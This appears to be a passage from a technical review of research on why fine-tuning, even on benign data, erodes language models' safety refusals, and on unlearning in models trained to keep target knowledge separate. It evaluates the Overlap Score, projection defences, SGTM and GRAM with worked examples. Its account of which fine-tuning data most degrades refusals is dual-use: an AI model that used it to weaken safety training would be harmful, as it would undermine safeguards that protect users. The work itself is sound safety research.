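In the example, the term $0.2\,xy$ gives $H_u g_u = (0, -0.2)$. So $x$ grows roughly as $t$, and $y$ drifts roughly as $-0.1\,t^2$. The safety loss is then about $50 \times (0.1\,t^2)^2 = 0.5\,t^4$.

| Time $t$ | $y$ | Safety loss | Cosine of task and safety gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
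| 0.1 | −0.001 | 0.00005 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.19 |

A check at the start finds no conflict. During training, the cosine turns negative almost immediately, but it is still only mildly negative when the safety loss has reached 0.5. The first-order estimate is correct at every point on this path, but it has to be recomputed as the model's parameters change.

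Springer and colleagues state the general case as the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The Fisher matrix has $d$ large eigenvalues, each at least $\lambda$, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$. In the example, $d = 1$ and $\lambda = 100$.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The task gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions: $\|P g_u\| \leq \varepsilon$, where $P$ projects onto those directions. In the example, this component is zero.
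- **Curvature coupling.** The curvature of the task loss pushes the path into the sensitive directions: $\|F^{1/2} P H_u g_u\| \geq \gamma$. In the example, the left side is $\sqrt{100} \times 0.2 = 2$.

The coupling moves the model into the sensitive directions by an amount that grows with $t^2$, and the safety loss grows with the square of that movement. Ignoring the error terms, the safety loss is therefore at least

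$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma\,t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2\,t^4}{8},$$

which equals $0.5\,t^4$ for $\gamma = 2$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

Damage from an initial overlap grows with $t^2$ instead, which is much faster at first. If the task gradient in the example had a $y$ component of 0.1 at the start, $y$ would first move as $-0.1\,t$ and the safety loss would be about $0.5\,t^2$. At $t = 0.1$ the loss would be about 0.005, a hundred times the damage from curvature alone.

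### Gaps in the fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues call the damage under these conditions structurally inevitable. Their proof doesn't support such a strong claim. It subtracts an error of order $t^3$ from a term of order $t^4$, and for small $t$ the error can be larger. The lower bound can then be negative, so it doesn't guarantee any damage.

The problem is more than a technicality. Change the safety loss to

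$$L_{\text{safety}} = 50\,(y + 0.1\,x^2)^2.$$

At the origin, this loss has the same gradient and curvature as before, so all three parts of the condition still hold with the same constants. But its minimum now lies along the curve $y = -0.1\,x^2$, which is almost exactly the path training follows. At $t = 1$ the safety loss is about 0.00005 instead of 0.5. If the minimum bends the other way, along $y = 0.1\,x^2$, the loss is about 2. The fourth-power term therefore depends on both the task loss and how the sensitive directions turn as the model moves.

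An appendix to the paper covers this turning and requires the coupling to outweigh it. The bent example doesn't meet that requirement. The main text omits the requirement and describes the effect of turning as a constant-factor correction.

The published formula also has a smaller error. It gives the growth as $\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$, but the proof ends with $\gamma^2 t^4$. The definition of $\gamma$ already includes the sharpness of the sensitive directions, so multiplying by $\lambda$ counts it twice. If the sharpness in the first example doubled, the safety loss would double, but $\lambda\gamma^2$ would quadruple.

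The exponent also depends on the optimizer. Adam rescales gradients, so a parameter with a small, steady gradient can move about as fast as one with a large gradient. If $x$ and $y$ moved at equal speed, $y$ would fall to about $-1$ by the time $x$ reached 1, and the safety loss would grow with $t^2$ and reach 50 instead of 0.5. Noise would make the effect less extreme in a real model, but a law derived for gradient flow may still not describe a typical fine-tuning run.

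The qualitative argument doesn't depend on these details. A task gradient orthogonal to every sensitive direction at the start can still lead to damage later, and a coupling of exactly zero would be a coincidence in a large network. The amount of damage depends on the size of the coupling, which the theory doesn't specify.

### The Fisher matrix and the Overlap Score

The paper's experiments test two parts of this explanation: whether the Fisher matrix has a few dominant directions, and whether movement in those directions is associated with harmful behaviour.

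For the first test, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. They treated each weight matrix separately and used a random projection to compress its gradients to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices fell steeply in every type of module. Some of this decline was guaranteed for any behaviour, because a Fisher matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. Only the decline among those 100 is informative. They don't report the same measurement for an ordinary ability, so this test can't show whether safety is unusual. Guo and colleagues did make that comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. By one common criterion, they counted 8 important directions for safety and 11 for science questions, so safety was only slightly more concentrated on this count.

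The second test uses the Overlap Score. Let $\Delta W$ be the total change in a weight matrix from fine-tuning, and $R$ the random projection. The score is

$$\text{OS} = \big(R\,\text{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^\top F\,\big(R\,\text{vec}(\Delta W)\big),$$

where $\text{vec}$ writes the matrix as one long vector. Apart from the compression, this is twice the quadratic estimate of the damage. In the first two-parameter example, the model has moved by $(1, -0.1)$ at $t = 1$. The score is $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$, and half of that is the safety loss of 0.5.

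Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
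| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the bad-advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, while SamSum, GSM8K and random Alpaca examples scored much lower. This is some evidence for the geometric picture. But bad medical advice isn't harmless training data, even if it contains no harmful requests, so separating it from dialogue summaries doesn't explain why harmless data break refusals.

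The selected Alpaca examples are a better test because they look like ordinary instructions. Earlier researchers had used an older Llama model to choose them for their gradient similarity to harmful data. On Llama-3.2-3B, full fine-tuning on these examples raised harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples, but the Overlap Score didn't clearly separate them from the benign datasets. The score also fits GSM8K poorly. GSM8K raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.78 for risky financial advice, but it is in the group with much lower overlap.

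Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection, or the diversity of the Alpaca dataset, may explain the failure on the selected examples. Projecting to 4,096 dimensions typically adds an error of about 1/64 to the cosine between two vectors. If the true cosines between the weight change and the safety gradients are smaller than that, the score mostly reflects how far the weights moved. Dividing the score by the squared length of the weight change would help separate the direction of the change from its size.

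Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues propose that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make the original Fisher matrix less relevant, or that curvature matters more under LoRA. They tested neither explanation. The score's failure matters in practice because many developers fine-tune with LoRA, and LoRA training on risky financial advice raised Llama's harmfulness to 4.71, higher than full fine-tuning did.

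### Does the score predict anything?

Springer and colleagues present the Overlap Score as a way to assess risk in advance, using only the fine-tuning data and a precomputed Fisher matrix. But the formula contains the weight change $\Delta W$, so a developer has to finish fine-tuning before computing it, and by then could test the model on harmful requests instead. The score may still help a developer locate damage in particular layers or notice a change that the available safety tests miss, but the experiments don't show that it can forecast damage from the data alone.

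A high score also doesn't show that curvature caused the movement. In the two-parameter example, the score is 1 at the point $(1, -0.1)$ whether $y$ drifted there through curvature or had a non-zero gradient from the start. So the experiments can't distinguish the new mechanism from ordinary first-order conflict.

None of them measures the fourth-power law. A direct test would record the safety loss at several early points in training and check whether it rises about 16-fold when training time doubles. Springer and colleagues instead point to earlier reports of sudden safety failures, including one in which refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps. A fourth-power curve is flattest at the start, so an early drop fits first-order overlap at least as well. A smooth rise in the loss can also produce a sudden failure, because a model either refuses a request or answers it.

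They didn't measure the curvature coupling either. They describe the necessary second-order analysis as computationally prohibitive, although they also recommend that practitioners estimate $\gamma$ before training. The full matrix $H_u$ is indeed far too large to compute, but the condition uses only its product with $g_u$, and two gradients on the same data are enough to estimate that:

$$H_u\,g_u \approx \frac{g_u(\theta^* + \eta\,g_u) - g_u(\theta^*)}{\eta},$$

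with a small number $\eta$. In the example, $\eta = 0.01$ gives the gradients $(-1, -0.002)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and their difference divided by 0.01 is $(0, -0.2)$, as before. Taking the dot product of this vector with the gradient of each safety example, and then the root mean square of the results, gives an approximate value for the coupling. This would take little more computation than the Fisher matrix that they already estimated.

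The same quadratic formula can give a forecast before training if an estimated update replaces the finished one. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) use this forecast to choose fine-tuning data. They compute gradients on the original model, estimate the weight change that one training step on a set of examples would cause, and select examples that help the target task while keeping the formula's value on a reference set below a limit. They then compared the predicted values with the measured KL divergence from the original model on held-out reference data. As they varied the limit, the rank correlation was 0.967 for medical questions and 0.670 for emotional-support conversations.

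These correlations concern how much the model's outputs changed, not whether they got worse. In the emotional-support runs, scores on the reference tasks improved, and a looser limit tended to improve them further. In the medical runs, a looser limit tended to make them worse. Jung and colleagues' reference sets covered stereotypes, truthfulness, maths and general knowledge, and they didn't test refusals.

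In the medical runs, SAFE-DRIFT reduced the TruthfulQA score by 0.038, compared with 0.062 to 0.083 for the other selection methods. But it also raised accuracy on the medical questions by less, 0.015 compared with 0.021 to 0.039 for the other methods.

The one-step estimate would also miss the damage that Springer and colleagues describe. In the two-parameter example, the starting gradient points only along $x$, so an estimate based on it predicts no damage. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their local approximation may fail when updates grow large, particularly in reinforcement learning.

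### Fixed and recomputed projections

Springer and colleagues argue that projecting updates away from sensitive directions gives only temporary protection, and that no existing defence can detect the curvature effect. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it assumes ordinary gradient flow without projection. In the first example, removing the $y$ component from every update keeps $y$ at zero permanently, even if the developer chose that direction only once, at the start. Checking only the first gradient, or using it to select data, gives no such protection.

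A fixed projection fails when the sensitive direction changes. The next table shows the safety loss after ten steps of size 0.1, for the original safety loss and the two versions with a bent minimum. The fixed projection always removes the $y$ component. The recomputed projection is one-sided and uses the current safety gradient at every step.

| Safety loss | No projection | Fixed projection | Recomputed projection |
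|---|---|---|---|
| $50\,y^2$ | 0.41 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| $50\,(y - 0.1\,x^2)^2$ | 1.83 | 0.50 | 0.0045 |
| $50\,(y + 0.1\,x^2)^2$ | 0.0058 | 0.50 | 0.0051 |

When the minimum lies along $y = -0.1\,x^2$, the fixed projection does more damage than no projection, because it stops the model from following the curve. The recomputed projection works well in all three cases, but not perfectly. It does nothing at the first step, when the safety gradient is zero. Each later step is straight, but the minimum may be curved, so the model ends up slightly to one side of it. Taking a hundred steps of size 0.01 instead of ten of size 0.1 reduces the 0.0045 in the middle row roughly a hundredfold.

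Springer and colleagues make an exception for projections that developers keep updating to follow the sensitive directions. Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning, from the previous section, recomputes its safety directions whenever it finds a conflict, so the claim about all existing defences is too broad. Recomputing still requires a good estimate of the safety gradient, which is hardest to obtain close to the minimum, where noise can dominate.

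Other defences fix their directions in advance. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes a method for guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless. The method computes a safety subspace from the original model's activations and keeps it fixed throughout fine-tuning. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also compute a projection once and apply it to every gradient, and they add a penalty on changes to internal features linked to refusals.

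Their results suggest that a fixed projection can help considerably. Across three tasks on Llama-3-8B, an average of 66.0% of answers to malicious prompts were unsafe after plain fine-tuning, compared with 9.8% after the combined method. With the projection alone, the models gave fewer unsafe answers than with most competing defences. Protection weakened as the learning rate rose. In one series of runs, the share of unsafe answers increased from 35% to 68% with the combined method and from 53% to 80% with plain fine-tuning. This fits the idea that a fixed projection becomes less reliable as the model moves further from its starting point, but larger steps could weaken safety for other reasons.

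Peng and colleagues' projection avoids part of the curvature problem. As in COP, the method for repeated removal requests, the projected weight changes satisfy $\Delta W\,x \approx 0$, here for the layer inputs $x$ that harmful prompts produced in the original model. If this held exactly in every layer that training changes, the model's activations on those prompts would stay the same however large the steps were. But they project only one matrix in each layer they protect. Training can change other weights, and the inputs reaching the protected matrix then no longer match the stored ones. They give this as their reason for adding the penalty on internal features.

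Springer and colleagues didn't test any projection method. A useful experiment would compare a fixed projection with one recomputed during training, using the same data and step sizes, and measure how far the sensitive directions turn.

### Are safety directions sharp?

In the theory, refusals are fragile because safety depends on a few sharp directions. Guo and colleagues also found a few dominant directions, but their extra safety training made the Fisher matrix about a hundred times flatter in most layers. Both findings can hold because a few eigenvalues can dominate even if all of them are small. But for the same change in weights, a hundredfold drop in the eigenvalues should cut the predicted damage by the same factor, and the models with extra safety training still lost most of their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

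One possible explanation is that a confident model looks flat only near its starting point. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and answering, and refuses with probability 0.999. The Fisher value with respect to the difference between the two logits is $0.999 \times 0.001$, or about 0.001. To make the two choices equally likely, that difference must change by 6.9. The quadratic estimate of the KL divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.001 \times 6.9^2$, or about 0.024, but the true value is 0.69, because the curvature rises as the model becomes less certain. A Fisher matrix from the original model can therefore badly underestimate the damage, even if it identifies the right directions.

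The second part of the condition, initial orthogonality, is also in some doubt. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites evidence that the directions important for safety overlap substantially with those for general abilities. A few safety directions could still dominate, but an ordinary task gradient is less likely to start out orthogonal to them. If it isn't orthogonal, first-order damage begins immediately and grows with $t^2$, and a gradient comparison that protects those directions individually is more likely to detect it.

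## Models trained to keep the target knowledge separate

Gradients interfere only through shared parameters, so a model that stores the target knowledge apart from everything else should lose less when developers remove that knowledge. Most of the evidence for this is indirect. Researchers have varied the data or the update but not the model, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of entanglement (the sharing of representations or parameters between two bodies of knowledge).

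### The entanglement score of 2024

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, varied the data. They are a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who matched forget losses across networks. They worked with image classifiers and took each training image's embedding $\phi$, the network's internal representation just before the final layer. Their entanglement score divides the spread within the retain and forget sets by the distance between them:

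$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\|\phi_i - \mu_R\|^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}\|\phi_j - \mu_F\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_R - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu_F - \mu\|^2\right)},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the mean embeddings of the two sets and $\mu$ is the mean over all the data. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with retained images at 0 and 2 and forget images at 4 and 6. The score is $2/4 = 0.5$. If the forget images move to 1 and 3, the sets overlap and the score rises to $2/0.25 = 8$.

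Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues picked forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores. Every unlearning method did worse on the highly entangled sets than on the less entangled ones. Methods that train on wrong labels did especially badly, perhaps because a retained image with nearly the same embedding picks up the wrong label too. But the sets contained different images, and may also have differed in how strongly the network had memorised them. The same paper found that stronger memorisation makes unlearning harder for most methods.

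### Selective Gradient Masking

To vary entanglement while keeping the data the same, researchers need some control over where a model stores what it learns. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, had developed such a method for another purpose. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) reserves a small part of every layer for one topic. In their main experiment the topic was biology, and the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units, or about 4 million of the model's 254 million parameters. Three rules apply during training:

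| Training text | Parameters used to predict | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Reserved only |
| A random 10% of other text | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| The remaining 90% of other text | All | All |

The first rule stops biology articles from changing the shared part of the model, and the second trains that part to work without the reserved parameters. Under these rules, the updates for biology and for other text share no parameters, so their dot product is exactly zero.

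This holds only for the masked updates. Biology text still passes through the whole model, so its unmasked gradient, which an unlearning method would use later, can be non-zero for any parameter.

### Six models with the same data

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used the masks to test the entanglement explanation. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology makes up about 3.7% of the text. Each model began with ordinary training and switched to SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps. They put the masked steps at the end because scattering even a few through training would have separated the topics substantially. Once some biology knowledge is in the reserved parameters, what the model learns from further biology text tends to be stored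 there even without a mask. They left the reserved parameters in place after training.

To check the separation, they averaged the final-layer representations over each test passage, scaled the result to length 1 and compared the clouds of points for different topics with three measures:

- The Variance Entanglement Score is the 2024 score.
- Maximum mean discrepancy transforms the points so that differences in the shape of the clouds also count, then measures the distance between the two means.
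- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points would have to move along each line to turn one cloud into the other.

By all three measures, biology moved further from the other topics as the share of masked steps grew. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the suite resembles two groups of three models more than an evenly spaced series. Biology also moved away from its neighbours (medicine, chemistry and the environment), about two-thirds as far. The control comparison was between those neighbours and the remaining topics, which the masks treat alike. These also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as far.

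They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using any information about the masks. One was weighted gradient ascent with a retain term. Another was RMU, aimed at layer 7 of 16 and updating the feed-forward weights of layers 5 to 7. The third, weight divergence regularization (WDR), trains on the retain set and rewards distance from the original parameters:

$$L_{\text{WDR}} = L_r(\theta) - \lambda\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2},$$

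where $n$ is the number of parameters and $\theta_0$ the original model.

Wybitul and colleagues ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds. They compared the models at the point where the biology loss had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct token had fallen by about a third. The table shows how many times greater the damage, measured as the rise in loss, was in the most entangled model than in the most separated ones.

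| Method | Other topics | Neighbouring topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 | About 4 |
| WDR | 1.3, with overlapping errors | Same ordering, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 | No clear ordering |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the clearest result, and its trade-off curves fell into the same two groups as the entanglement measures. Retain losses were about a hundred times smaller under RMU than under WDR, so the fourfold difference under RMU is between very small amounts of damage. The model with 20% masked steps also did about as well under RMU as the separated models, which its entanglement doesn't explain. WDR may have gained least because its loss doesn't use the forget set, so its updates don't target biology.

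None of the methods trained on the text about neighbouring topics, so under weighted gradient ascent, separation protected knowledge that the retain set didn't cover.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone, since the masks may have altered other properties of the models, such as where knowledge is stored. SGTM concentrates biology knowledge in a few parameters, which might make it easier to remove even if the representations overlapped as much as before.

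The models also differed in how much biology they knew. Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained with masks throughout, before they removed anything, was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Because the models started from different losses, the same rise in loss may not mean the same amount of forgetting, and it isn't obvious which models this favours. Each level also had only one trained model, because the five seeds varied the unlearning and not the original training. Still, the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so this is much better evidence than a comparison of different forget sets.

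### From representations to gradients

Wybitul and colleagues report no gradient cosines or dot products in the main text or appendices, so the link from entangled representations to conflicting gradients remains an inference.

It is a plausible inference. Take one linear layer with input $x$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is $\delta x^\top$, so for one forget example and one retain example

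$$G_f \cdot G_r = (\delta_f \cdot \delta_r)\,(x_f \cdot x_r).$$

Less overlap between the inputs brings the product closer to zero. If the inputs have a cosine of 0.8 and the output gradients a cosine of $-0.5$, the weight gradients have a cosine of $-0.4$. Reducing the inputs' cosine to 0.2 changes this to $-0.1$. But if the output gradients are at right angles, the weight gradients have a cosine of zero however much the inputs overlap.

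The entanglement measures also don't capture $x_f \cdot x_r$. Suppose every biology passage has a representation very close to $(0.8, 0.6)$ and every other passage has one very close to $(1, 0)$. The spread within each group is almost zero, so the entanglement score is also almost zero, which counts as clean separation. Yet the two representations have a cosine of 0.8, so gradients in a layer that takes them as input can still interfere strongly. The final layer may also be a poor guide to layers 5 to 7, where RMU makes its changes.

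Shilov and colleagues measured the size of gradients but not their direction. They had trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Even with the masks off, Spanish text mostly updated the reserved parameters. In the rest of the model, Spanish and English text produced gradients of similar size, even though other tests suggested that it held little knowledge of Spanish. They conclude that the direction of the gradients probably matters too, and leave that question to future work.

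Chen, Amiri and colleagues (2026) plot gradient alignment in *CURE*. They argue that gradients conflict when the circuits (the parts of the network that produce a given behaviour) for the forget and retain sets overlap. When a standard method was used to unlearn user data from a film recommender built on Llama-2-7B, the update direction switched frequently early in training. The direction was steadier with CURE, which sorts components into forget-specific, retain-specific and shared groups and updates each group differently. But CURE changes the update without changing the model's entanglement, so the plot can't show whether a less entangled model would have had less conflict.

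Wybitul and colleagues' six models would allow a direct test. Someone could compute the forgetting and retain gradients for each model at several points during unlearning, then check whether the more entangled models have more negative dot products and whether that difference accounts for the extra damage.

### Entangled concepts in image generators

Like the 2024 work, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026; not the GRU team) relates entanglement to damage by varying the target. The team erased concepts such as "horse" from text-to-image models and recorded activations at one layer for many prompts. Their entanglement coefficient $\hat\kappa$ is the share of a target's activations that lie within a set distance of an activation from a related concept.

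They tested thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. On average over five targets, no method suppressed the target in more than 90% of direct requests while also scoring above 80 on neighbour preservation. That score measures how often a classifier recognises the right object in images of related concepts, and the original model scores 100. The table shows the results for STEREO, one of the most aggressive methods. The last column gives the average distance the neighbours' activations moved.

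| Target | $\hat\kappa$ | Neighbour preservation | Movement of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 | 75.9 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 | 234.2 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 | 233.4 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 | 240.9 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 | 257.0 |

Damage rises with entanglement, almost in proportion to $\hat\kappa$. But four of the targets are closely grouped, so the proportionality depends mostly on the castle. The coefficient also leaves much of the castle result unexplained, because STEREO destroyed two-thirds of the castle's neighbours despite the low overlap. Some of STEREO's damage was general, since it also lowered the average score for unrelated concepts to 71.

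With five more targets and four methods, average preservation fell steadily as $\hat\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. $\hat\kappa$ also depends on when the researchers measure it. For the castle, it was 0.27 halfway through generating an image and 0.77 at an earlier step, although the ranking of the targets was fairly stable across steps.

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that some damage is unavoidable. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest remaining chance that any prompt produces the target, $\gamma$ the average movement of activations for all other concepts, and $L$ a limit on how fast the chance of producing a concept can change as activations move. Then

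$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}.$$

The argument is that cutting the chance of a horse from near 1 to $\varepsilon$ requires moving the horse activations by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of the region those activations occupy, so these concepts move as well.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, so it is less convincing than the measurements. One assumption requires every activation in the horse region to move, including those from prompts about donkeys. This excludes an edit that moves the horse activations and leaves the donkey activations in place. The proof also needs a regularity assumption, because the bound compares a share of the horse region with an average over all other concepts. If only one concept in a hundred overlaps with horses, moving that one adds very little to the average, however large $\kappa$ is.

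### Several tasks on one backbone

Entanglement is built into networks that perform several tasks with one set of shared layers, called a backbone. *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph that a company must stop using to identify people but may still use to recognise actions. Making the network forget one label can damage its other tasks on the same image, or the same task on other images.

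For a retained example with loss $\ell_i$, they show that removing the forget set and retraining changes the loss by approximately

$$\rho\,\nabla \ell_i^\top H_r^{-1}\,\nabla L(D_f),$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the forget set relative to the retain set and $H_r$ is the curvature of the retain loss. This is the same curvature-weighted overlap that Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail found for linear regression. But the formula compares the original model with a retrained one, so it gives the change that even perfect unlearning would bring. It doesn't include the extra damage from an imperfect method.

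The curvature also affects which update does the least harm. Suppose the retain loss is at its minimum, with curvature 100 in the first parameter and 1 in the second, and the ordinary gradient on the forget data is $(1, 1)$. To raise the forget loss by 1, a step along that gradient moves both parameters by 0.5 and raises the retain loss by about 12.6. The best step moves them by about 0.01 and 0.99 and raises the retain loss by about 0.5. Comparing gradients wouldn't distinguish the two steps, because the retain gradient is zero here.

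Their method gives each task its own subspace within a shared LoRA update and penalises overlap between the subspaces. It then projects the forgetting gradient against three retain gradients in turn. These come from other images on the same task, other tasks on the same images, and the remaining data. The experiments used indoor photographs with three tasks: labelling objects, estimating depth and estimating the angles of surfaces. An overall score measured the deviation from the ideal outcome, with lower values better. When the network had to forget object labels, the ablation gave these results:

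| Version | Deviation |
|---|---|
| Full method | 16.0% |
| Without separate subspaces | 20.5% |
| Without protection for other images on the same task | 76.6% |

Separate subspaces helped, but protecting the most closely related data helped far more. The subspaces separate only the updates, and the backbone stays as entangled as before. All the experiments used images, so the relative benefit of the two may differ for language models.

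### Removing the reserved parameters

Shilov and colleagues designed SGTM to make unlearning by gradient steps unnecessary. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero, which removes whatever the model has stored there. They compared the resulting model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

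They express each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. On biology, where a high penalty is the goal, SGTM reached 99% and the filters reached 95% and 96%. The other two columns show the side effects.

| Method | Neighbouring topics | General topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% |
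| SGTM | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general topics because they were trained on more general text with the compute that filtering saved. The 7% under the weak filter shows that removing biology articles from the training data harms neighbouring topics even without unlearning. SGTM's extra damage to those topics may partly reflect the loss of biology knowledge contained in the neighbouring articles.

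The removed knowledge was hard to restore. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology, the SGTM model took 350 steps to return to the ordinary model's biology loss, the same as the model trained with the strict filter, while a model unlearned with RMU took 50. SGTM also worked well when labels were missing. In the bilingual experiment, the model learned only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from about 965,000.

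Apart from the lost compute, the main drawback is that developers have to choose the topic before training. The full model also performs poorly on biology before the reserved parameters are removed, with a penalty of 85%, so a developer couldn't offer it to trusted users as an expert version. Looser masking reduced this penalty to 30%, and removing the reserved parameters still raised it to 88%.

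These models were small, and the researchers measured only losses. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a removable module for each sensitive topic. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the topic nearly as well as leaving its data out of training, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. LoRA adapters trained on top of a model trained on filtered data did about as well, except when several adapters were active at once or when half the training data had no labels.

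Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, hasn't used it in its production models. The researchers also list instruction-tuning as an open problem. This later training could teach the general parameters some of the sensitive knowledge again, unless developers also keep that knowledge separate during instruction-tuning.
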